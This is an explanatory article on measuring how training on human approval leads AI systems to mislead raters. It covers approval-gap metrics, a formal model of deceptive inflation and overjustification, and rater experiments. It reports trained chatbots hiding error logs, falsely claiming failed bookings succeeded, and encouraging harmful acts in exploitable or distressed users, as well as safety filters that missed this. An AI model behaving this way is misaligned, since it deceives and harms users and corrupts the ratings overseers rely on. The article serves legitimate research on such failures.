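# Measuring manipulation of human raters by comparing their ratings with ground truth

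## Raters, ground truth and the gap between approval and correctness

A rater is a person who judges the output of an AI system. Some raters are paid to work through long lists of answers, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. Developers use these ratings to train AI systems and to decide which of two systems is better. Both uses depend on people mostly approving of good output. But people may also approve of output that only looks good, and training that rewards approval can then push a system toward looking good. To find out whether this happens, researchers compare ratings with ground truth, which is a verdict on the same output that depends neither on the rater nor on the AI system's own account of its work.

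### How ratings train a system

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model, a program that generates text, to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a given output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score better with the reward model. They use the reward model in place of people because asking people millions of times would cost too much.

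Most of the raw material consists of choices between two outputs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the standard assumption about such choices as a formula. If outputs A and B have true scores G(A) and G(B), a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))),

where β is a positive number that grows with the rater's consistency. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Add ten points to every score and all the choices stay the same, so comparisons can teach a reward model which output is better and never whether either is any good. Lambert makes the same point about the data: the answer that a rater picks is often not correct, only clearer or less wrong than the alternative. For anyone who wants to compare ratings with ground truth this is awkward, and it is simpler to ask the rater whether one particular output is correct.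 A positive verdict of any kind (a "correct", a thumbs-up, a high score, a preference) counts as approval.

Ratings are also used to test finished systems. On Arena, a public website, visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better reply, and developers cite the resulting rankings.

Before the method became widely known through chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of short clips and had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from the same research of raters approving a failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and it was rewarded because the raters were watching a video in which it appeared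 to hold the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and Lambert describes RLHF as mostly shaping style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure. Human approval therefore matters most where ground truth is hardest to obtain, but experiments on raters have to use tasks where it is easy to obtain.

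### Why looking right can pay

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, how a person rates it, and the score that training uses in place of that person's rating. A system can exploit the training score without fooling anyone. When researchers rewarded a summarising model for ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text, it produced barely readable summaries, a flaw people could see at a glance. Getting people to approve bad output is harder, because the system is trained on the substitute score and not on the ratings people will later give. It is also more harmful, because people do not discard bad output they have approved.

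An answer that exploits a reward model can also mislead human raters, because the model learns from human verdicts and picks up their weaknesses. Wen and colleagues list several weaknesses that earlier work had found: people overlook subtle errors, rely on shortcuts, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. If a confident tone raises the reward model's score for a wrong answer, it may well raise the rater's opinion of it too.

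Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would increase its reward in training, but they stress that the system may never act on the incentive, for lack of data, training or capacity. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute much of what Wen and colleagues concluded from their experiment. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that production systems trained on user feedback have shown this behaviour, but they question how much of it appears in ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings.

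### Misleading and manipulation

Misleading a rater means making her estimate of an output's quality less accurate, and informing her means making it more accurate. These definitions follow Lang and colleagues, who state them formally and count underestimates as errors along with overestimates. Manipulation is influence that wins a rater's approval by exploiting weaknesses in judgement. Comparing ratings with ground truth measures misleading directly, because it checks accuracy. Manipulation has to be inferred, by arguing from what the outputs contain or what else changed that the influence worked by exploiting a weakness in judgement.

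Manipulation and rater error can each occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists as one tactic making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. If the advice is sound, she ends up with a correct belief, and a comparison with ground truth won't reveal the manipulation. Conversely, a system that repeats a common factual error in plain, neutral words may mislead the rater without playing on any weakness.

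There is no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions by four ingredients (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find each of them hard to measure. Tests for intent tend to require knowing what the system expects and values, which researchers cannot directly observe in a language model. Researchers could test for covertness by asking people whether they noticed the influence, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself may nudge them toward yes. More recent work still emphasizes some ingredients over others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, which makes secrecy essential. Accuracy against ground truth is a narrower target than any of these ingredients, but it is easier to measure because researchers can count correct and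 incorrect ratings.

### Where ground truth comes from

Mathematics is the clearest case. A problem with a known solution has an answer key, which serves as ground truth and is hidden from the rater. Because the key is fixed before the AI system responds, a fluent explanation cannot change it. However, the key usually covers only the final answer, not the reasoning.

For computer programs, the equivalent is a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program must produce. APPS, the set of programming problems that Wen and colleagues used, has an average of 34 tests per problem. Their raters could write their own tests, but in a pilot study they wrote only about 2.4 simple ones per program, so a faulty program could pass the raters' tests and still fail the suite. The suite is independent because the people who wrote it had no time limit and never saw the program under test,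 and because a computer runs it, so the result doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks. A suite can still miss bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which deals with automatic checkers, treats even its strict checker as a working substitute for correctness, because a false positive rate of zero applies only to the cases tried.

When no program can decide whether an answer is correct, researchers turn to experts with unlimited time. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions on passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people without a time limit settled the correct choice for each question, whereas Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes. The experts' verdict serves as an answer key, but it is only partly independent of the raters' judgment. The experts had more time, there were several of them, and they judged each question before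 any AI system had argued for an answer, but they are also people and may share some of the raters' blind spots. On some questions the experts disagree, or no accepted answer exists.

The remaining source of ground truth is the eventual outcome. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures her that they are growing when they are not. She may be happy with it for months, until she tries to withdraw the money. The outcome is independent of her rating because her opinion did not produce it. It must also reach her by a route the system does not control, such as a balance statement from the bank rather than one the system wrote. Outcomes are also noisy, since good advice sometimes ends badly.

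### Counting approvals against correct answers

Once each output has both a rating and a ground-truth verdict, it falls into one of four boxes.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater approves** | correct approval (a) | false approval (b) |
| **Rater rejects** | false rejection (c) | correct rejection (d) |

Let N be the number of all outputs. The approval rate is (a + b)/N and the share of correct outputs is (a + c)/N. The approval gap is the approval rate minus the share correct. The correct approvals cancel, which leaves

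approval gap = (b − c)/N,

or false approvals minus false rejections, divided by all outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses a close relative for automatic checkers, the average reward from the checker minus the share of outputs that a stricter check accepts.

The false approval rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, b/(b + d). It differs from the share of approved outputs that are wrong, b/(a + b), which a person who relies on the ratings would most like to know.

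In an invented example, raters judge 100 answers before an AI system is trained on approval and another 100 afterwards. In both rounds, 50 answers are correct.

| Invented figures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 33 |
| Correct answers rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 17 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% |
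| Share correct | 50% | 50% |
| Approval gap | 10 points | 25 points |
| False approval rate | 40% | 66% |

A developer who looked only at approval would report a gain of 15 points, but correctness did not change. Nearly all the new approvals went to wrong answers, and the raters' total errors rose from 30 to 41.

The gap has a blind spot, because the two kinds of error offset each other. Raters who wrongly approve 20 answers and wrongly reject 20 have a gap of zero and are wrong 40 times in 100. It also depends on how good the system is. If p is the share of correct outputs, f the false approval rate and m the share of correct outputs that raters reject, then

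approval gap = (1 − p)f − pm.

If the raters from before training, with f at 40% and m at 20%, judged a weaker system that is right only 30% of the time, the gap would grow from 10 points to 22, even though they judged just as they did before. A study should therefore report the false approval rate next to the gap. That rate can still be hard to compare between systems, because they may fail on different questions and some errors are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues address this by calculating it only on questions that their system got wrong both before and after RLHF.

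### What else produces a gap

A rater who finds a task hopeless and tosses a coin approves half of the answers. If the system is right 20% of the time, the gap between approval and correctness is 30 points, even though the system has not influenced her. A rater who approves everything to finish quickly has a false approval rate of 100%. Difficulty, haste, carelessness and leniency all have the same effect on these measures as persuasive wrong answers.

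Before any RLHF, the raters in Wen et al. already approved 41.0% and 46.7% of the wrong answers in two versions of the reading task, not far from the 50% expected from a coin flip, and 29.6% of the wrong programs. The systems they were rating had learned to imitate existing answers and programs but had not yet been trained to win approval. These figures are probably inflated because they cover only questions that the systems before and after RLHF both got wrong, which are likely to be hard ones. Even so, a study that found a false approval rate of 45% after training, without measuring the rate before, would provide very little evidence of manipulation.

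It is therefore more informative to measure how the gap and the false approval rate change when one thing changes and the rest stays the same. One way is to change only the AI system. Wen and colleagues had the same pool of raters judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which, and no rater saw a question twice. They also checked other explanations for the rise in errors. A few gullible raters could not account for it, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and training set-up, made more errors on outputs from after RLHF. Raters had not stopped trying either. On the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds per program after RLHF, compared with 540 before.

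A design like this can establish that raters judge the second system's outputs less accurately, but not why. Chandna and colleagues found that the training process had cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A system trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can improve only by sounding right. That makes it a poor guide to training in which the system can read the full passage.

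The other option is to keep the output fixed and change only what the rater knows. Some raters might learn how things turned out before they give their verdict, while others judge without knowing. Or one group might answer a question from the passage alone while another also reads the AI system's argument. If the group with the argument does worse, the argument misled them, since both groups read the same passage and its difficulty cannot explain the gap.

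## Models and simulations of training on approval

Comparing ratings with ground truth can show that raters approve more wrong answers after training than before, but not why training would have that effect. Two papers from 2024 study that question without human raters. Lang and colleagues model a rater mathematically and prove what follows from training a system on the rater's choices. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, carry out the training with language models playing the users.

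### A rater who sees only part of the work

In Lang and colleagues' model, an AI system moves through a sequence of states, such as the successive conditions of a computer on which it is installing software. Each state has a reward, and the true score of the sequence, G, is the sum of these rewards. The system sees every state, but the rater sees only an observation of each, such as what the system's commands print to a log, and different states can produce the same observation.

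The rater forms a belief from the observations, assigning a probability to each sequence of states that might have produced them. She values the work at its average true score under that belief, which is called the observed score, G_obs. If a silent log leads her to assign a 70% probability to a job worth 10 and 30% to a job worth 0, the observed score is 7, whatever really happened. She chooses between two logs using the earlier formula for choices between outputs, with observed scores in place of true ones.

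Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs (up to a constant) and trains the system to maximise it. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Since actions can have uncertain results, Lang and colleagues judge a policy by two averages over the sequences it produces: J, the average true score, and J_obs, the average observed score. Training optimises J_obs, although the rater wants a high J.

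The rater in this model weighs possibilities by their probability, and her values never change. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic and expect problems with real people to be at least as bad. They also prove that if she knew the system's policy exactly and updated her beliefs perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. The problem therefore seems to arise because she interprets a silent log by what she expects such a system to do, and her expectations don't keep up as training changes its behavior.

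### Errors in both directions

For any one sequence of states, the rater's error can run either way:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

For any one sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero. A policy's average errors are taken over the sequences it produces. Formally, a policy misleads if it raises either average error relative to a reference policy, and informs if it lowers either. The two errors correspond to false approvals and false rejections, except that they vary in size.

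A system that does good work and makes it look bad is also misleading the rater under this definition, but training on approval gives it no reason to. Training rewards more overestimation and less underestimation. Lang and colleagues name the undesirable form of each:

- **Deceptive inflation.** Compared with the reference policy, the average overestimation error is higher and so is J_obs. The system looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
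- **Overjustification.** The average underestimation error is lower, but so is J. The system has removed some of the rater's doubts at a cost greater than the benefit.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two because it involves giving the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

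Neither definition mentions intent. "Deceptive" here describes a pattern in scores and errors, so researchers can apply the term without knowing a system's internal reasoning, including what a language model expects or values, which is difficult to find out.

### Why training must produce at least one of them

Theorem 4.5, the main result of Lang and colleagues, assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that the rater forms beliefs and chooses as described above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs. If this trained policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy would not get the highest J_obs, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy.

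The proof is short. For every sequence of states, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because whichever error is not zero is exactly the difference between the two scores. Averaged over a policy's sequences, this becomes

J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻).

The approval gap is likewise false approvals minus false rejections. The trained policy looks better than the best policy (higher J_obs) but is worse (lower J), so its J_obs − J is larger. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation error lower. Higher overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

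If the best-looking policy is also the best one, nothing goes wrong, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often that is the case. It does imply that a worse policy can come out on top only if the rater's errors favour it by enough to cover the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*: the trained policy's evaluation error, J_obs − J, must exceed the best policy's by at least the true score lost in training.

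### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a system that installs software for an Nvidia graphics card. It first installs the drivers, which earns 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Success earns another 10 points, and failure loses 5. The rater sees only the log. Normally the log records both successes and failures, but the system can add an instruction that discards error messages. A failed attempt then leaves the same log as no attempt. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so each one loses the system a further r points.

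In one of the paper's test cases, r is 1 and the installation works half the time. A success is worth 11 and a logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater values both correctly. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but it leaves a log that mentions only the drivers. The rater thinks it equally likely that the system stopped there and that it hid a failure, so she values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Each policy's score is the average of its values for success and failure.

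| Installation works 50% of the time, rater's suspicion 50% | True score (J) | Observed score (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Install drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log any error. Training instead selects the policy that hides errors, because it looks one point better to the rater. On average, the rater overestimates the error-hiding policy by 1.5 points and does not overestimate the honest one, so this is deceptive inflation. The error-hiding policy is actually half a point worse than the honest one, a loss well below the 1.5-point overestimate.

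To prevent this, the rater would have to think a hidden failure at least 5/6 likely, or about 83%, when she sees a silent log. A logged failure looks like −4 to her, and a silent log looks like 1 minus 6 times the probability she gives to a hidden failure, so the silent log looks better until that probability reaches 5/6. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), so a rater who minded hidden failures much more, with r at 5, would need to think a hidden failure only 50% likely.

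However, making the rater more suspicious does not solve the problem. In another test case, the installation works only 10% of the time, so the system should install the drivers and stop. The rater is now 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| Installation works 10% of the time, rater's suspicion 90% | True score (J) | Observed score (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Install drivers and stop | 1.0 | −4.4 |
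| Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Stopping is the right decision, but it leaves a silent log and looks bad to this rater. Training selects the policy that attempts a hopeless installation and logs the failure, which shows the rater that the system hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is below one third (but not zero), training won't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the rater is. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because the two leave the same log when the installation fails and hiding sometimes leads to a visible success.

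In the first case, the ratings are 1.5 points higher than the ground truth. In the second, the trained system's rating and true score are both −2.5. Comparing ratings with ground truth can therefore detect deceptive inflation but not overjustification, which shows up only when someone compares the trained system's true score with that of a better policy. A gap between rating and true score also doesn't prove that training went wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best available action also looks better than it is.

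In a second example, the system installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation produces no output by default, so skipping it leaves the same log. Under the paper's formula, with even odds of success and a one-point penalty for long logs, training selects skipping if a rater who sees no output from this step thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy was installed. At 90%, she overrates the skipped installation by 4.5 points. Below 30%, the system switches on detailed logging that she does not want to read. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a synthetic rater's choices, and the systems switched behaviour where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example.

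### Concealment and argument

Lang and colleagues tried modeling what the rater saw, instead of assuming, as ordinary RLHF does, that she saw everything. With the synthetic rater, whose beliefs they knew exactly, this led to the best policy in three of the four cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed. The exception was the CUDA example with even odds. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases under her belief, however many comparisons she makes. The reward model can therefore greatly overvalue a success with error messages switched off, which again gives the system a reason to hide errors.

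Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs in this detail, and later work tries to rely less on such knowledge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model on what the rater saw instead of on the full record when her restricted view is her only handicap. Li and colleagues replace the model of beliefs with a monitor, a second AI system that reads the full record of the work and reports deception. A verifier checks these reports and turns the valid ones into penalties. They report 26.0% better results than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. Their guarantee requires the verifier's errors to be small, and their tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

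A larger omission for anyone studying manipulation is that the system in the original model never talks to the rater. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the system can affect what the rater sees only by acting on that environment. They mention that an AI system might itself report the outcome of its actions, but deliberately leave this out. The model therefore covers concealment, such as deleting an error message, much better than argument, such as a fluent defence of a wrong answer. One could count the system's message as part of the state, but would then have to specify, as part of the rater's belief, how convincing each message is, which is what studies of persuasion are meant to measure.

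The model also leaves out time, because the rater scores only the interaction. *RLHS* (2025), by contrast, deals with raters who mispredict what will happen to them afterwards.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied conversations with a chatbot trained on feedback from ordinary users, which companies get for free, instead of on ratings from paid annotators. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and placed it in four environments.

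| Environment | Situation | What won approval in training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble, steal or take drugs | Encouraging the user |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claiming success, casting doubt on the plan, or ignoring the error |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Steering the user toward it by leaving out the risks |
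| Political-questions | A user asks about a politicised topic and lets an opinion show | Agreeing strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. The users were also simulated. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action-advice, where Williams and colleagues found Llama unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. Williams and colleagues then treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.

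The training used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad and does not need pairs of outputs to compare. In each cycle, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, the simulated users rated them, and KTO made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. Training continued until the ratings stopped improving.

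Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved acceptably, apart from some conversations in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy-talk conversation, the chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets, and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found the same effect in all three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model they tried, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

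Booking-assistance resembles Lang and colleagues' installation example, since in both a tool fails out of the user's sight and admitting the failure lowers approval. But the booking chatbot also talks to users in ways their model doesn't include. Besides claiming that a booking had gone through, it asked users whether they really wanted to travel, given the weather at the destination. It can ask this without saying anything false, so checking each sentence against the facts could miss it.

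### When two users in a hundred are exploitable

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is implausible for therapy-talk, since many people would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged to do something they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into a group that would reward harmful encouragement and a group that would not. The chatbot received notes on each user, and the notes on the first group included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

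Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to behave properly with almost everyone else. In one pair of test users, the messages and notes were almost identical except for the users' character traits, yet the same trained model gave good advice to one and harmful encouragement to the other. The traits must therefore account for the change in advice. Inferring manipulation requires this sort of evidence, which a total count of wrong answers doesn't provide.

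Training on approval can reward a system for giving harmful advice to a small minority of users. Suppose, in an invented example, that 2% of users are exploitable. They rate good advice 5 out of 10 and harmful advice 9, while ordinary users rate good advice 8 and harmful advice 2. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 5 = 7.94, and giving everyone harmful advice earns 2.14. Giving harmful advice to the exploitable users and good advice to the rest earns 8.02. This is just 0.08 points more than giving everyone good advice, and only a system that can tell the two groups apart can get it.

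The behaviour is hard to detect from outside because exploitable users are a small share of all users. Suppose the approval gap is 5 points for all users before training, and training raises it to 75 points among exploitable users but leaves ordinary users' ratings unchanged.

| Invented figures | Ordinary users (98%) | Exploitable users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap before training | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
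| Approval gap after training | 5 points | 75 points | 6.4 points |

The last figure is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 75, so a 70-point rise among 2% of raters moves the average by only 1.4 points. Suppose a study collects 1,000 ratings before training and 1,000 afterwards, and that 10% of ratings are initially false approvals and 5% are false rejections. The standard error of the change is then about 1.75 points, which is larger than the effect. A study with 50 raters also has a 36% chance of including no exploitable raters.

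Splitting the results by group would reveal the problem, but only if the researcher knew which trait to split by, and that trait may look irrelevant. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users and replaced the hints about gullibility with a preference for red or blue. The chatbot learned that users who preferred red would reward harmful encouragement, and it learned this faster than it had from the hints. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

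Paid annotators are harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a system usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A laboratory study with anonymous raters would therefore find general effects, such as the rise in errors that Wen and colleagues measured, but would give a system no opportunity to pick out the most vulnerable people. A small effect in such a study does not show that the effect would also be small for a chatbot that remembers its users.

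### Tests and remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on standard public benchmarks. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by checking whether a model's answers and its feedback on written work changed when the user stated an opinion. A third measured toxic language. Models trained only on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original model. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference from the original.

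The harmful behaviour carried over to kinds of conversation that the researchers had held out of training, and sometimes to entirely different environments. For example, a model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings. The benchmarks didn't detect this behaviour because they didn't contain the situations that triggered it.

The attempts at prevention had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from ordinary safety training into every round. Even at up to 75% of the training data, these examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but they improved the model's scores on the public tests. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

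They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, though no version was clearly best. In booking-assistance, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Although the filter's input included the failed tool call and its instructions explicitly classed hiding errors from the user as deception, it still passed many of these conversations. In therapy-talk, the filter caught the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful from training on the borderline ones that remained.

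### Simulated users as evidence

Researchers know the ground truth in a simulation because they create it. They wrote the failed booking into the conversation and made certain users exploitable. They can also train a model several times from the same starting point, changing one factor each time. The experiments of Williams and colleagues are therefore good evidence that ordinary training on thumbs-up data can cause targeted harm if some users reward harmful replies and the system receives any information that helps identify them. A comparable experiment on the public would be unethical, and repeated deployment with real users would also be expensive.

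These simulations do not show how susceptible real people are, because the researchers set the simulated users' susceptibility themselves. They instructed the simulated users how to respond, and in action-advice they gave users who took the harmful step a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. The booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues reply that they need only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, and the 2% result supports this. It is less certain how well a system could find that minority in practice, since the favourite-colour experiment used a 50% share and a clue that matched the groups exactly. The chatbot may also have learned what pleases another copy of Llama, which may not be what pleases people. For most kinds of harm, the judge that measured the results was also a language model.

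A hidden instruction can also lead a deployed assistant to target vulnerable people, without any training on approval. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. Scripted customers either mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, or said the opposite in an otherwise identical message. Twelve of the models used the customer's distress or financial trouble as a reason to take the promoted option. One told a customer that because things were so tight she should take a $150 travel voucher, when a $420 refund was available. Across the nine open-source models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than the matched statement did, and mentioning anxiety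 raised it by 6.7 points.

Scripted customers can't be fooled, so Jiang and colleagues point to experiments with people. In one, by Sabour and colleagues, GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective multiplied participants' odds of choosing the inferior option by five to eight, and the participants still rated the advisers as helpful. In another, by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, a model's tendency to attempt manipulation did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A simulation like that of Williams and colleagues measures attempts, so even an accurate count of them would be a poor guide to how many people would give in.

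## Experiments that check raters against an answer key

Measuring how many people a trained model fools requires real raters. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human work to compare people's verdicts with known answers before and after a model went through RLHF. They wanted to know whether ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people when nobody intends it to. Most earlier researchers had built misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or by training it on deliberately flawed scores, so it was unclear whether their findings applied to normal training.

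The raters approved far more wrong answers after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues dispute the cause of these errors but not their number, so the details of the experiment's design matter.

### Two tasks and three training scores

In the reading task, the model gets a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and must choose one answer and argue for it. The QuALITY questions had four choices. Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes, so a model that guesses is right half the time. In the programming task, the model gets a problem from APPS and writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test.

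Wen and colleagues wanted to imitate normal practice, so they did not use the answer key or the raters to score answers during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models in separate runs. They trained the task-specific model on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments, taken from an earlier AI debate experiment that gave judges no time limit. They trained the general model on 38,716 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena) had cast on replies about any subject.

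For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in the pilot study had written only a couple of simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in each suite, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The full test suite, used to measure correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

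The models, Llama-2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming, were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate examples, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming. They then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model in small steps toward outputs with higher scores.

### The raters and their questions

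For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, and kept 35. All were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10. Everyone first judged ten practice outputs. The researchers then dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and programmers who appeared to submit ChatGPT's work or wrote careless tests.

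They did this screening before the main experiment, so the experiment's results could not influence who stayed. But the screening removed the people who were easiest to persuade, and a less selected group would probably have approved more wrong answers both before and after training. Selection matters even more where there is no answer key, because the choice of raters then changes the standard itself, not only the estimate of how well people meet it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

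The readers had three minutes with a 5,000-token passage, roughly 3,700 words. Reading it through would take about a quarter of an hour, so they could only skim or search it. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The interface blocked copying, so they could not paste the code into a chatbot. None of the raters knew which model had written an output.

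Raters judged each output on a five-step scale, from certain that it was wrong to certain that it was right. Wen and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint as approval and all others as rejection, so a rater who chose "not sure" was marked correct if the output was wrong and mistaken if it was right. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task) to encourage raters to look for the right answer.

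Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per task: 100 that the models before and after RLHF both got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They then reweighted the results to match the full set of questions. The false approval rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is based on about 100 questions per set-up. With one rating per question for each model, the standard error of a change in the rate would be about 7 percentage points.

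### What happened after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false approval rate rose by 18 to 24 points in every set-up, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with only 100 questions. Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely increased. For the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how changes in reward can cause abrupt changes in a model's behaviour.

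These figures also allow a rough split of the raters' errors into false approvals and false rejections. The approval gap is false approvals minus false rejections, and the error rate is their sum. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap grew by 11.2 points. The error rate grew by 7.4 points. Out of every 100 answers, raters therefore wrongly approved about 9.3 more and wrongly rejected about 1.9 fewer, which means most of the increase in approval went to wrong answers.

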